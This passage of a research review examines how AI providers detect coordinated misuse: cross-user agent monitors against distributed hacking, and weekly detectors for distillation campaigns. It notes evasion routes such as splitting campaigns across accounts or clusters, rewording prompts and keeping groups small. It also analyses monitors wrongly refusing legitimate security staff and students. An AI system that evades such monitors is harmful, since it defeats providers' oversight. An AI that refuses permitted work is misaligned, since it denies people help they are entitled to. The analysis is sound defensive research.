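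The way accounts coordinate can help distinguish legitimate activity from a campaign. In the Twitter study, large groups posting the same web links within a minute pointed towards a campaign, while large networks of retweets, which show whose message is being repeated, pointed towards legitimate activity. But this pattern came from ten campaigns, and a new campaign could retweet more. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* notes that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in separating harmless from harmful coordination.

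### What counts as a coincidence

Claiming that a group is coordinating depends on how one would expect people to behave if they acted independently. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested this on 26 known influence operations and seven kinds of action, such as reposting or using a hashtag. For two accounts that acted on the same items, they measured the time between the accounts' actions and compared it with the gaps that result when the times are redrawn at random. A pair scores high if random times seldom put its actions as close together.

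The result depends on which patterns the random times preserve. The simplest way of randomizing preserves only the overall period of activity, so two people who always post at lunchtime can look coordinated. A second way preserves each account's daily habits, and a third preserves each item's burst of popularity, so that two people who react to the same news don't stand out. The researchers treated each kind of action in each operation as one case. Their theory predicted easy detection in 84% of cases with the simplest method but only 36% with the third.

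Their theory also shows why small campaigns are hard to find. Suppose the scores of unrelated pairs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In an idealised population of n accounts, a fast test can detect a small group of k coordinating accounts if the average score of its pairs exceeds

√n / (k − 1).

Among 10,000 accounts, this test needs an average synchrony of about 1 to detect a group of 100, and about 2 to detect a group of 50. An attacker who halves the size of each group therefore roughly doubles the synchrony needed for detection.

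Real populations, unlike the model, contain other tightly connected groups. With daily habits preserved, the theory classed 51 cases as impossible to detect. A search still found a group significantly denser than chance in 47 of them, but only 15 of those groups contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection plausibly would. When the researchers combined all kinds of action, the median precision for accounts was between 4% and 22%, depending on the version of chance, and most of the flagged accounts were ordinary comparison accounts. Iannucci and colleagues conclude that a dense cluster is not evidence of coordination.

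Some of their other results were better. One of the simpler versions, using only reposts, reached a median F1 of 0.62, higher than any earlier method had achieved on these operations. The researchers suspect that the benchmark makes the simple versions look better than they are, since the platform may have caught mainly operations that made no effort to imitate ordinary timing.

### Finding templates in chatbot logs

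*LPDetective*, which Luo, Shen and Wu presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2025, examines messages sent to chatbots rather than likes and posts. The method is meant to stop automated programs, or bots, from using up the computing power of services that don't require a login. It assumes that a bot reuses one prompt and changes only small parts of it.

The system first groups messages by fingerprint, a set of technical features that helps recognise a user without a login. Within each group, it measures how different two messages are by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other and dividing by the length of the longer message. Two 400-character messages that differ by 20 changes have a distance of 0.05, the cutoff the researchers chose for clustering. They measure the distance between two clusters by the two least similar messages, one from each cluster, which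 prevents the chains that SynchroTrap allows.

Next, the system compares the messages in a cluster, keeps the text they share and replaces the rest with a wildcard. For example, several requests for advertising plans became a rule that matches the same request for any product. The system checks new messages against all its rules, adds up the weights of the matching rules, and can refuse a message whose total reaches 1.

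The main test used 118,000 messages sent to Microsoft's Bing Copilot on one day in March 2024. Bing's existing rules, which use signals such as mouse movements and the reputation of internet addresses, had labelled 28.2% of them as coming from bots. Engineers hand-labelled the messages in two public collections of chatbot conversations. Luo and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates, but the rates in the last column follow from their other figures.

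| Messages | Labelled as bot | Recall | Precision | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 28.2% | 93.4% | 94.6% | 2.1% |
| WildChat | 15.8% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 1.1% |
| ChatLog | 14.0% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 0.8% |

All these rates are per message. If bots sent only 1% of messages and the Bing rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 31%. Raising the clustering cutoff from 0.05 to 0.3 reduced F1 on the Bing data from 0.94 to 0.76, because the rules became less accurate as the clusters grew more varied.

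Some of the most common rules might match ordinary users. One contains the words "Not answered, Scored 1.00, Not flagged", which resemble the text beside a question in an online quiz. Students who copied questions from the same quiz software would all send those words. Another matches a request to shorten a paragraph without losing important information, which anyone might copy from a page of prompting tips. The paper does not break down false alarms by rule, so it is unclear whether these two rules caused any.

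The researchers did not test staff who paste a company template, but the method suggests that the system could mistake them for bots. If several bank support agents used similarly configured office computers, the system might put their messages in one group. A long template with only a name and a case number changed would fall well within the cutoff and become a rule. The rule would then match any agent who pasted the template, even from a different computer, because this step checks only the text. That match would mislabel the agent as a bot, and the rule's weight would determine whether the system also refused the message. Even a correct "bot" label shows only that the account is automated, and a developer's script can look the same as an attacker's.

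### From Likes to free text

A Like has an exact target and time, so a detector can check directly whether two accounts liked the same Page on the same day. Requests to a language model are free text, so a detector must first decide whether two of them match, which adds another source of error. LPDetective largely avoids these errors by requiring nearly identical wording, but an attacker can use a model to reword each request.

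Cao and colleagues distinguish constraints that come from an attacker's mission from those that come from limited resources. Someone who sells Likes can't vary the target, because the customer has paid for Likes on one Page. Someone who copies a model by distillation can ask many different questions, so the mission leaves a weaker pattern. Resource constraints apply to AI services better than mission constraints do, because attackers there also have to pay for accounts, computers and internet addresses, and may reuse them.

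SynchroTrap's minimum cluster size would be harder to apply to chatbot logs. A minimum of 200 accounts would avoid flagging most support desks and still catch an operation like the one with 5,380 accounts that Anthropic described, but it would miss an attacker with ten. Missing so few accounts might be acceptable when the harm is a few extra Likes, but ten could be enough to get help with a cyberattack.

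## Clustering the work of AI agents across accounts as it happens

The monitor for AI agents that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 adds up suspicion, and a handful of requests can be enough to trigger it, whereas SynchroTrap has a minimum of 200 accounts. It also works faster than Facebook's systems, which searched through past actions, because it decides on each request before the agent gets an answer.

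### From one account's history to many accounts

The approach goes back to the benchmark of covert misuse that Brown and colleagues published in 2025. They needed questions that leading models refuse and weaker models can't answer, because otherwise an attacker gains nothing by collecting the answer in pieces. A language model wrote 7,500 candidate questions in biology. Filters for correctness, harmfulness and difficulty left 57, and the researchers dropped the seven most similar, leaving 50. A second set of 15 questions covered cybersecurity.

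The tested defence keeps up to 30 prompts for each user, the ones a small classifier scored as most suspicious, regardless of when they were sent. A language model then reads these prompts together and labels the user harmful or benign. Keeping the 30 latest prompts worked less well, because hundreds of ordinary prompts soon displace the few suspicious ones.

Reading the prompts together improved the ranking of users, but most flags were still wrong. At thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful cases, precision was between 13% and 19%. The paper also lists false-positive rates of 81% to 87% at these thresholds. These seem to be the share of flags that were wrong, since each equals 100% minus the precision beside it. The share of legitimate users flagged could be much lower.

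This defence relies on stable accounts. Brown and colleagues argued that opening extra accounts costs an attacker money and takes effort, and that switching between them may look unusual, but they accepted that a determined attacker could do it. Their 2026 monitor still keeps a list of the most suspicious examples, but attaches it to a cluster of similar requests instead of an account. The provider no longer needs to know who sent each request, but the monitor's assessment of each user now depends partly on what strangers have asked.

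### How the monitor handles a request

For each new request, the monitor goes through five steps:

1. A classifier gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, without looking at other users.
2. A second model computes the request's embedding.
3. The monitor sends the request to the nearest cluster, or opens a new one if no cluster is similar enough.
4. If the request is suspicious, the monitor stores an excerpt in the cluster's memory, together with the score and an identifier for the session.
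5. If the request itself is suspicious enough, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence, a language model reads a summary of the cluster and its most suspicious examples. It then allows or refuses the request.

Most requests skip the last step, so the extra delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic. The third step also takes little computation, because the work for each request grows only in proportion to the number of clusters. Comparing every cluster with every other one for each request would take far longer.

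A monitor that reviews 1% of requests could interrupt considerably more than 1% of conversations, because an agent may send dozens of requests in one conversation. The researchers count a conversation as a false alarm if even one of its requests is refused.

### What each threshold controls

Three thresholds determine which requests the language model reviews.

| Threshold | If the provider lowers it | If the provider raises it |
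|---|---|---|
| Similarity needed to join a cluster | Clusters become larger and more mixed, so unrelated users share a memory | Clusters become smaller, and one campaign may end up in several |
| Suspicion at which a single request goes to review | More requests go to review on their own account | The monitor relies more on evidence from other requests |
| Total suspicion at which a cluster triggers review | A few mildly suspicious requests are enough | Review comes later, after an attacker has received more help |

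A legitimate user is refused only if one of the three thresholds sends the request to review and the language model then judges it harmful. Higher thresholds reduce the number of reviews, but the model's instructions determine how many of those reviews end in a wrongful refusal.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single request goes to review at a score of 0.8, and a cluster triggers review when its five highest scores add up to at least 2.0. Someone publishes a flaw in software that hospitals use, and security staff at five hospitals each ask an agent to check whether their server is exposed. Each request scores 0.45. The first four bring the cluster's total to 1.8 and are answered at once. The fifth brings it to 2.25, so that hospital's request goes to review even though it asked for the same thing as the others. A sixth hospital would also face review, because the total remains above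 2.0.

Clusters with more innocent traffic are also more likely to raise false alarms. Suppose that legitimate requests have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The five highest scores add up to about 1.8 on average in a cluster of ten requests, and about 2.4 in a cluster of a hundred. The busier cluster would usually trigger review even though its users behave no differently from those in the quiet one.

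A monitor that reads each conversation separately doesn't have this problem, because extra traffic from other people doesn't change a conversation's score. If a provider calibrates the cross-user monitor's thresholds in a quiet month, the false-alarm rate may rise as the service grows.

### The test with simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 distributed hacking tasks, with either 10 or 100 benign conversations for each attack conversation. They compared it with a standard monitor that has no memory of other users. The last column of the table assumes about 27,200 benign conversations in the larger test and a tenth as many in the smaller one.

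| Benign traffic | Monitor | Recall (campaigns) | Benign conversations refused | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Cross-user | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% | 64 to 84 |
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% | 74 |
| 100 times | Cross-user | 65.8% | 1.47% | 400 |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% | 400 |
| 100 times | Cross-user | 85.0% | 4.30% | 1,170 |
| 100 times | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% | 2,450 |

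The cross-user monitor did better than the standard monitor at both traffic levels. In the smaller test, it caught the equivalent of three to six more of the 50 tasks at similar false-alarm rates. In the larger test, it caught about five more at the same false-alarm rate, or matched the standard monitor's recall with fewer than half as many wrongful refusals.

With only fifty tasks, a recall of 65.8% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, assuming the tasks are independent. The lead over the standard monitor is more reliable than that margin suggests, because both monitors were tested on the same attacks.

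A campaign counts as caught after one refusal, however late, so the researchers also counted the harmful steps an attacker completed before that refusal. With 100 times as much benign traffic, their figure for long delays was 25.4 steps for the cross-user monitor, at 85.0% recall, and 37.2 steps for the standard monitor, at 68.3% recall. For a campaign that a monitor missed, they used the full length of the attack, so part of the improvement may come from catching more campaigns rather than catching the same ones sooner.

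### What higher recall costs legitimate users

In the larger test, raising the cross-user monitor's recall from 65.8% to 85.0% catches about ten more of the 50 tasks, but it also increases the number of wrongly refused conversations from about 400 to about 1,170. That is about 80 more wrongful refusals for each additional task caught.

Many providers would probably accept that many interruptions to stop a serious cyberattack. But attacks made up about 1% of the conversations in this test, and they may be much rarer on a real service. If they made up one in 10,000 and both rates stayed the same, providers would interrupt about 8,000 conversations for each additional campaign they stopped.

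The rates would probably change with more benign traffic. With 10 times as much, the cross-user monitor had to refuse something in roughly 3% of benign conversations to reach a recall of about 85%. With 100 times as much, it had to do so in 4.30% for the same recall. Brown and colleagues report that its advantage over the standard monitor narrows as benign traffic grows, probably partly because harmless but odd-looking requests take up more of each cluster's list of suspicious examples.

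If the errors were independent, an engineer who runs 20 conversations a week would have a 26% chance of at least one wrongful refusal each week at the 1.47% rate, and a 58% chance at 4.30%. In practice, the refusals would probably fall mostly on people whose work lands in a suspicious cluster.

### Who the benign users were

The benign conversations came from existing collections of software and web tasks. One is Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*, which contains 67,074 recordings of an AI agent working on problems in 1,823 Python code repositories. Another, *SWE-bench* (2023), has 2,294 problems from 12 such repositories. *WebLINX* (2024) is about navigating websites through dialogue. Barres and Dong's *τ²-Bench* (2025) is a test of customer support in which a program plays the customer. It covers shops, airlines and phone companies, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), which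 used it to test a support agent.

Much of this "benign user" traffic therefore has no person behind it, but its subject matters more. A request to correct a date format or change a flight has little in common with a cyberattack, so the two should be easy for a monitor to tell apart. Early studies of Twitter campaigns similarly made detection look easy by using randomly chosen accounts for comparison.

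Security professionals are much harder to tell apart from attackers, because they examine the same systems with the same programs. A low average false-alarm rate could hide a very high one for them. If 1% of the 27,200 benign conversations had been defensive security work, and the monitor had wrongly refused something in half of those 272 conversations, the overall false-alarm rate would have risen only from 1.47% to about 1.95%.

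Brown and colleagues say the monitor works much better when the provider filters its traffic first, so that attacks aren't lost among many harmless conversations. Filtering could make the missing group more important. If a filter removed 90% of the benign conversations in this invented case but kept all the security work, security professionals would make up 10% of what remained. The same 136 refusals would be 5% of the remaining benign conversations, before counting anyone else's refusals. A provider could not use the false-alarm rates from software and web tasks to predict the false-alarm rate on the filtered traffic.

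*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later re-tested an adapted version with legitimate requests for the same help that attackers need. The version blocked nothing at thresholds chosen to keep wrongful refusals within 1%.

### What the reviewing model counts as misuse

Brown and colleagues give the language model that makes the final decision a written policy to follow. The model should first check whether the evidence comes from one session or several. It should treat similar offensive steps in several sessions as strong evidence of organised misuse, and repetition within one session as weaker evidence. It shouldn't refuse a request merely because the text mentions vulnerabilities, patching or bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. If the activity is isolated, defensive or educational, it should allow the request.

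Staff at the five hospitals are doing defensive work, which the policy permits, but they are also taking similar steps in several sessions, which the policy treats as a warning sign. Each stored example contains a score, a session identifier and a shortened excerpt. The model has no information about where the staff work or whether they have permission to test the server, unless the excerpt includes it. It could correctly conclude that the requests are related but misjudge the reason.

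The choice of policy also affects what counts as an error. This policy disallows capture-the-flag exercises, in which trainees break into systems built for practice, a choice Brown and colleagues say they made for testing. According to its own text, the policy is deliberately conservative and can block legitimate defensive work. If the monitor refuses to help a student with a practice exercise, it has applied the policy correctly, even though the student has done nothing wrong. A provider that wants to allow such exercises would need to change the policy and remeasure recall and the false-alarm rate.

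### Ambiguous examples that stayed in memory

Before settling on the final design, Brown and colleagues had six testers attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The testers could see its scores and clusters, and made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions. Their work showed that ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and that the monitor kept judging new requests alongside them, which caused false alarms that had little to do with the users being refused.

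Suppose, in the hospital example, that only the first four hospitals ask about the flaw, so the cluster's total is 1.8. Weeks later, after all four have repaired their servers, a student asks a related question for an essay. The question scores only 0.3, but it brings the total to 2.1, so it goes to review. The language model then reads it alongside four requests to test hospital servers. Nobody has established that those requests were harmless, so they still count as evidence.

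In the final design, the monitor removes duplicates from a cluster's memory, sorts the remaining examples by suspicion and gives the language model only the top few. Removing duplicates should help teams that use templates, because ten copies of one prompt no longer look like ten separate pieces of evidence. It would help the hospitals less, because their staff probably wrote requests in their own words. Sorting drops weak examples from the top few when stronger ones arrive, but if few do, an old ambiguous request could remain near the top.

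The testers also found that a campaign could be split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed review. Brown and colleagues then had the monitor compare each request with a set of related clusters instead of just one. This makes it easier to connect the parts of a campaign, but evidence from a wider range of strangers may also count against legitimate users, which would make false alarms harder to reduce.

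In testing, the monitor unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because attackers tried variations of the same jailbreak in several sessions, sometimes from different accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate rose early and then levelled off. These measurements cover only attackers, but legitimate users also repeat their own requests and make the same requests as other users. Measuring refusals of benign requests in the same way would show whether the monitor refuses hospital staff more often on a day when every hospital is asking about the same flaw.

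## Searching each week for groups of accounts that ask alike

The agent monitor adds up suspicion scores, so it works only when requests look at least slightly suspicious. Requests sent for distillation often don't look suspicious at all. For example, someone who wants to copy a model's skill at arithmetic can send it thousands of ordinary school problems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation campaigns that made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

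In an October 2026 preprint, independent researcher Khilar studied whether a provider can find such a campaign from requests alone, after linkage has failed. The detector ignores whether a request is harmful. Each week it looks for a group of accounts that are unusual in the same way, and it raises an alarm if the group stands out more than groups of ordinary users did in earlier weeks.

### From requests to a weekly alarm

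Suppose fifty accounts spend a week on maths problems. The detector gives each account a topic fingerprint, a list of numbers that summarises what its user asked about. It compares the fingerprint with the previous four weeks' traffic to isolate what is unusual about the account. It then fills in a table, with one row and one column per account, that shows which accounts are unusual in the same way. It picks the most coherent group from this table, scores it, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set from past weeks.

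Khilar tested the detector on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each internet address as an account. In the main tests, a simulated attacker controlled 50 of the accounts and sent about 1,640 requests a week through them. That is about 33 requests per account, as many as a typical legitimate account sent, so volume did not distinguish the attacker's accounts from legitimate ones.

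### One account's fingerprint

The detector builds a fingerprint from the embeddings of an account's requests. It uses several hundred probes, which are randomly chosen directions in the space of embeddings. A probe turns each request into an arrow of length one, whose angle depends on how far the embedding lies along the probe's direction. The detector then adds up the arrows:

ρ(ω) = sum over the account's requests x of exp(−i ω·φ(x)).

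Here φ(x) is the embedding of request x, ω is the probe, and each exp term is one arrow, written as a complex number. Four requests on one topic might give arrows at 10, 15, 15 and 20 degrees, which add up to an arrow almost four units long. Four requests on unrelated topics might give arrows at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which cancel out.

Some topics are always popular, so the detector subtracts what ordinary traffic would produce. For a single probe, the calculation is

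y = (ρ − n × μ) / (σ × √n),

where n is the account's number of requests, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for one ordinary request in the preceding four weeks. Suppose that μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.5, counting only the horizontal part of the arrows. An account with 36 requests and a total of 16.2 gets (16.2 − 7.2) / 3 = 3, which puts it three standard deviations above normal. The full version also corrects for correlations between probes.

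### Accounts that deviate in the same direction

For each pair of accounts, the table contains the dot product of their corrected fingerprints, divided by a constant. To find a group, the detector gives each account a weight so that the squares of the weights add up to one and the weighted sum of all the entries is as large as possible. These weights are called the top eigenvector. The group is the smallest set of accounts that together hold half of the total weight.

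One person with a strong interest can dominate this calculation. Suppose a student who asks only about chemistry has the fingerprint (0, 6), and three of the attacker's accounts each have (2, 0). The student's entry with herself is 36, while every entry among the attacker's accounts, including each account's entry with itself, is 4. Khilar's remedy, called hollowing, scales every fingerprint to length one and sets each account's entry with itself to zero.

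| Accounts that share the weight | Weighted sum, plain table | Weighted sum, hollowed table |
|---|---|---|
| The chemistry student alone | 36 | 0 |
| The attacker's three accounts equally | 9 × 4 / 3 = 12 | 6 × 1 / 3 = 2 |

The detector picks out the student when it uses the plain table and the attacker when it uses the hollowed one. Before hollowing, it also subtracts the week's average fingerprint, so that a change in what everyone asks about doesn't link particular accounts. This example omits that step. Hollowing prevents false alarms about people whose interests no one else shares, but not about a class of chemistry students, whose fingerprints point in the same direction.

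The study tests three versions of the detector. The plain and hollowed versions each examine one group from the table of the same name. The multi-group version examines up to 20 groups from the hollowed table and keeps the highest score.

### Scoring the group

All three versions use the same score. It compares how concentrated the group's requests are at two scales, relative to requests drawn independently from ordinary traffic:

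score = log(concentration by broad topic) − log(concentration of near-duplicates).

Suppose the fifty accounts' maths problems are 60 times as concentrated by topic as ordinary requests but only twice as concentrated in near-duplicates. Their score is log 60 − log 2 ≈ 3.4. A support desk that pastes one template all day might also be 60 times as concentrated by topic but 20 times as concentrated in near-duplicates, so it would score log 60 − log 20 ≈ 1.1.

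Khilar designed the score believing that distillers remove duplicates while ordinary groups repeat themselves. Further tests contradicted this explanation. Sending exact repeats of some problems lowered the plain version's recall only from 79% to 73%, and putting every problem behind a fixed template did not hide the campaign. A support desk therefore can't count on its template to keep it from being flagged. This was one of many results that surprised Khilar, who wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and found that 74 failed.

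### Thresholds from past weeks

A threshold that a provider sets once and keeps can produce more false alarms than intended. Khilar set one using early weeks, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the detector fired in 12% of later clean weeks. Those weeks contained more extreme individual users than any of the early ones, and overall traffic had drifted.

A common shortcut is to build artificial clean weeks by drawing accounts at random from many real weeks, or by shuffling requests between accounts. This breaks up the groups of ordinary users that the detector has to tolerate. If three hundred students work on one problem set and the provider scatters their accounts over fifty artificial weeks, none of those weeks contains the large group of similar requests that a deadline produces. The threshold is then set too low, and the next real deadline sets off an alarm. For the same reason,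 randomising the times of Twitter posts without preserving bursts of news made unrelated users look coordinated. In Khilar's simulated traffic with strongly grouped ordinary users, calibration on randomly drawn accounts gave one detector a false-alarm rate of 31% and another 100%. Calibration on whole past periods gave 0.6%.

The detector therefore scores whole past weeks the same way it scores the current one, comparing each with the month before it. The threshold is the value that only 1% of those past scores exceed. Even so, most of the methods in the study missed the 1% target on whole weekly populations. With thresholds from the eight preceding weeks, the plain version of the detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, and the methods Khilar compared it with had rates from 2.9% to 14.2%.

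Having few weeks of data also makes a 1% false-alarm rate hard to verify. Like accounts from one team, samples of accounts from the same week are not independent, because they share that week's deadlines and news. In one test, 960 samples from 24 weeks produced no false alarms, but by Khilar's calculation that rules out only rates above about 12%.

### The benign-coordination barrier

The detector finds a most coherent group every week, whether or not an attack is under way, because ordinary users also form groups. A campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive of these legitimate groups. Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier. If M is the highest score of any legitimate group in a week, and α is the false-alarm rate the provider accepts, the barrier is the lowest value B for which

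probability that M ≤ B is at least 1 − α.

Suppose the highest legitimate score lies between 1 and 1.5 in most weeks but reaches 3.3 in the one week in ten when a large problem set is due. A campaign that scores 2 would stand out in nine weeks of ten, but a threshold below 2 would raise a false alarm in 10% of clean weeks. A provider that wants false alarms in only 1% of clean weeks has to set the threshold at 3.3 or higher, and then it misses this campaign every week.

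A single group of ordinary users who ask alike can be enough to make a detector miss attacks. Khilar simulated traffic to an image classifier from populations of 100 accounts, and gradually made the queries within groups of ordinary users more similar. Recall for the tested attacks stayed at 100% at first, but dropped to zero once each population contained a single tight group.

A provider can measure the barrier without having seen an attack, because it depends only on legitimate traffic. Khilar compared the strongest pattern in the hollowed table for real weeks with the strongest one after shuffling requests between accounts. A threshold set by shuffling is misleading, but this comparison shows how far ordinary users depart from independence. The pattern was 1.14 times as strong in real weeks as in shuffled ones during the first period of the WildChat logs and 2.22 times as strong during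 a later period, so a threshold that suits the first may not suit the second.

### A limit on recall

Some legitimate groups might not merely outscore a campaign but behave exactly like it. No detector that sees only requests can then do well, however it scores them. Let R be its recall, α its false-alarm rate, and π the probability that a clean week contains such a group. The proof in Khilar's study takes three steps:

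1. A clean week with the legitimate group looks just like a week with the campaign, so the detector raises an alarm equally often in both. That probability is R.
2. Clean weeks with the group therefore contribute π × R to the false-alarm rate.
3. All clean weeks together contribute α, so π × R can't exceed α. Dividing by π gives R ≤ α / π.

Over 1,000 clean weeks, 100 of which contain the group, a false-alarm rate of 1% allows ten alarms. Even if all ten fall in the weeks with the group, the detector fires in only 10% of those weeks, so it can catch at most 10% of campaigns. The limit falls to 2% if the group appears in half of all weeks, and to 1% if it appears every week, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

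The bound assumes that the legitimate group produces every possible combination of requests with the same probability as the attacker's accounts, and that it appears independently of what everyone else asks. A bank's support desk may fail the second condition, because its busiest weeks come when the card system breaks down and customers are asking about their cards too. In principle, a detector could use such differences to tell a legitimate group from an attacker's accounts.

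However, small differences only raise the limit; they do not remove it. If the detector's alarm rates for the campaign and the legitimate group can differ by at most d, the same argument gives R ≤ α / π + d. If d is 20 percentage points, the limit in the example rises from 10% to 30%.

### One test on 17 later weeks

Khilar developed the detectors on 24 test weeks and kept adjusting them after seeing the results, which tends to make performance look better than it is. So Khilar then fixed every setting and ran the detectors once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, using the 31 weeks before those only for calibration. The simulated distiller used maths problems from a public training set. To represent a legitimate customer comparing models, Khilar added groups of three or ten accounts that ran GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems.

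| Added to the sample of accounts | Plain version fires | Hollowed version fires | Multi-group version fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (false-alarm rate) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Distillation from 50 accounts | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Model test from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Model test from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| Random real requests from 50 accounts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are percentages of samples of 64 to 252 accounts. Except in the first row, an alarm counted only if the detector raised none on the same sample without the addition.

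All three versions caught the campaign in most samples at a false-alarm rate of about 2%, twice the intended rate. The 2% estimate is uncertain because the false alarms came from only two or three of the 17 weeks. Over 16 consecutive clean weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm was about a quarter. Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its anti-distillation system, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, but the article doesn't say whether that is a share of requests, accounts or something else.

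In the development weeks, between 94% and 100% of the accounts flagged by the plain version belonged to the attacker. But the flagged groups held only 12% to 31% of the attacker's accounts, or roughly 6 to 15 out of 50. This is partly because the selection rule stops at half of the total weight, so even if 50 accounts shared all the weight equally, it would pick only 25 of them. Khilar recommends treating a flagged group as a starting point for human review.

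The precision is high partly because the attacker held between 14% and 50% of the accounts in a sample. On a service with 100,000 accounts, an attacker with 50 would hold only 0.05%.

### Customers who test a model

A model test from ten accounts set off the detectors as often as distillation did, which is the table's most worrying result for legitimate users. The hollowed version reacted much less to a test from three accounts, but this was due to the number of accounts rather than their purpose, so an attacker with three accounts would probably escape it too.

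Whether the detector raises an alarm depends most on how narrow and unusual the topic is. In the development weeks, the plain version caught 94% of campaigns that used school maths questions written by people and 79% of those that used machine-generated ones, but only about 1% of campaigns based on a broad collection of instructions. Legitimate tests followed the same pattern. School maths set off the alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, while MMLU, an exam that covers many subjects, did so in only 2% to 7%. Khilar concludes that the detector finds a coordinated shift of topic, not distillation itself.

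The false-alarm rate of 1.9% excludes these tests because Khilar added them separately. Suppose that in one year a provider has one week with a campaign, five weeks in which a customer tests models from ten accounts, and 46 other weeks. At the hollowed version's rates, the provider could expect one correct alarm, five alarms about customers and about one other false alarm. About one in seven alarms would be correct, and the false-alarm rate for weeks without a campaign would be about 12%.

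If the provider then recalibrated on that year to bring the rate back to 1%, recall would fall. Customers' tests appeared in about one clean week in ten, so the bound would limit recall to about 10% if the tests were identical to the campaign. The matching alarm rates in the table suggest that these detectors can hardly tell the two apart. But the requests may not be identical, and a detector that used other features, such as writing style, might still separate them.

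The bound also gives a rough idea of how rare close lookalikes were in the test. At 100% recall and a 1.9% false-alarm rate, groups identical to the campaign can have appeared in at most 1.9% of clean samples. That is plausible for WildChat, where people mostly chatted. Companies that test models are probably more common among a provider's paying developers, so the same detector could do much worse there. Khilar says the most important next step is to take a measurement on a real provider's logs.

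Khilar simulated a test for campaigns that slows down a flagged group in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether other accounts take over its work. Because the weeks are random, the chance of a coincidence can be calculated exactly without relying on past traffic. Twelve weekly rounds take a quarter of a year, and any legitimate accounts in the group get slower service in the chosen weeks. A legitimate team of 20 accounts that shared a queue of tasks also set off the test in 82% to 98% of runs, because its work moved to other accounts too.

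### When attackers hold few of the accounts

The results get much worse in larger populations. Khilar kept the campaign at 50 accounts and 1,640 requests while adding more and more legitimate accounts from across the year. The table shows the plain version's recall, with the threshold chosen in hindsight to give a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%.

| Accounts in the population | Attacker's share | Recall |
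|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% |

When Khilar gave the detector the attacker's true list of accounts, the group scored above the threshold at every size. The detector failed because it picked other groups first.

The multi-group version largely solved this problem, finding the same campaign in 93% to 100% of cases in populations of up to 10,000. But those results also relied on thresholds chosen in hindsight. With thresholds set in advance, its false-alarm rate was at least 5% in populations of 5,000 to about 7,500. The flagged groups also contained more legitimate accounts. Only 54% to 73% of the accounts in them belonged to the attacker, which would put 16 to 42 legitimate accounts under suspicion for each campaign found. When attackers held 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that kept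 false alarms near the intended rate and still caught campaigns reliably.

Detection may be even harder on real services. Collecting accounts from different weeks breaks up legitimate groups that share a deadline, just as artificial clean weeks do. The study also left out the least active accounts, and an internet address is only a rough stand-in for an account. A campaign whose requests follow the same pattern as ordinary users' may be impossible to detect from requests alone.

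The method works better as an addition to linkage. When a provider already knew 30% of an attacker's accounts, adding the 50 accounts most similar to them in the hollowed table raised the share found to between 96% and 100%. These tests again used thresholds chosen in hindsight and assumed that the provider knew the size of the campaign. The added accounts also included legitimate users. If the attacker had 50 accounts and the provider knew 15, only 35 remained to be found, so at least 15 of the 50 added accounts were innocent.

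A follow-up study, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), expanded such a list using the times at which requests start and answers finish. Starting from 20% of a group's accounts, the method ranked the rest above unrelated accounts with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. It has the same weakness. Timing can show that accounts share software but not why, so a company that spreads one queue of jobs over several of its own accounts looks exactly like a campaign.

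### A simpler test on the whole stream of requests

A provider can also skip the search for groups and check whether a batch of requests, from one user or many, differs from ordinary traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, take 1,500 incoming requests at a time, which they call a traffic window, and compare their embeddings with those of past legitimate requests. The difference between the two sets is

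average similarity within the window + average similarity within the past requests − 2 × average similarity between the two.

Similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If all three averages are 0.40, the difference is zero. If the requests in the window are more alike, averaging 0.50, and the other two averages stay at 0.40, the difference is 0.10. The detector raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 95% of the differences between two sets of legitimate requests.

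In tests with 14 combinations of attackers and legitimate users, this method flagged 0.3% of legitimate windows. It caught 59.0% of windows in which attackers sent 5% of the requests, 93.7% when they sent 10%, and 100% when they sent 25%.

The false-alarm rate was lower than the 5% that a threshold at 95% might suggest, because the detector compares each new window with 20 sets of past requests and averages the results, while Liu and colleagues set the threshold from single comparisons, which vary more. With only one comparison per window, the rate was 5.3%.

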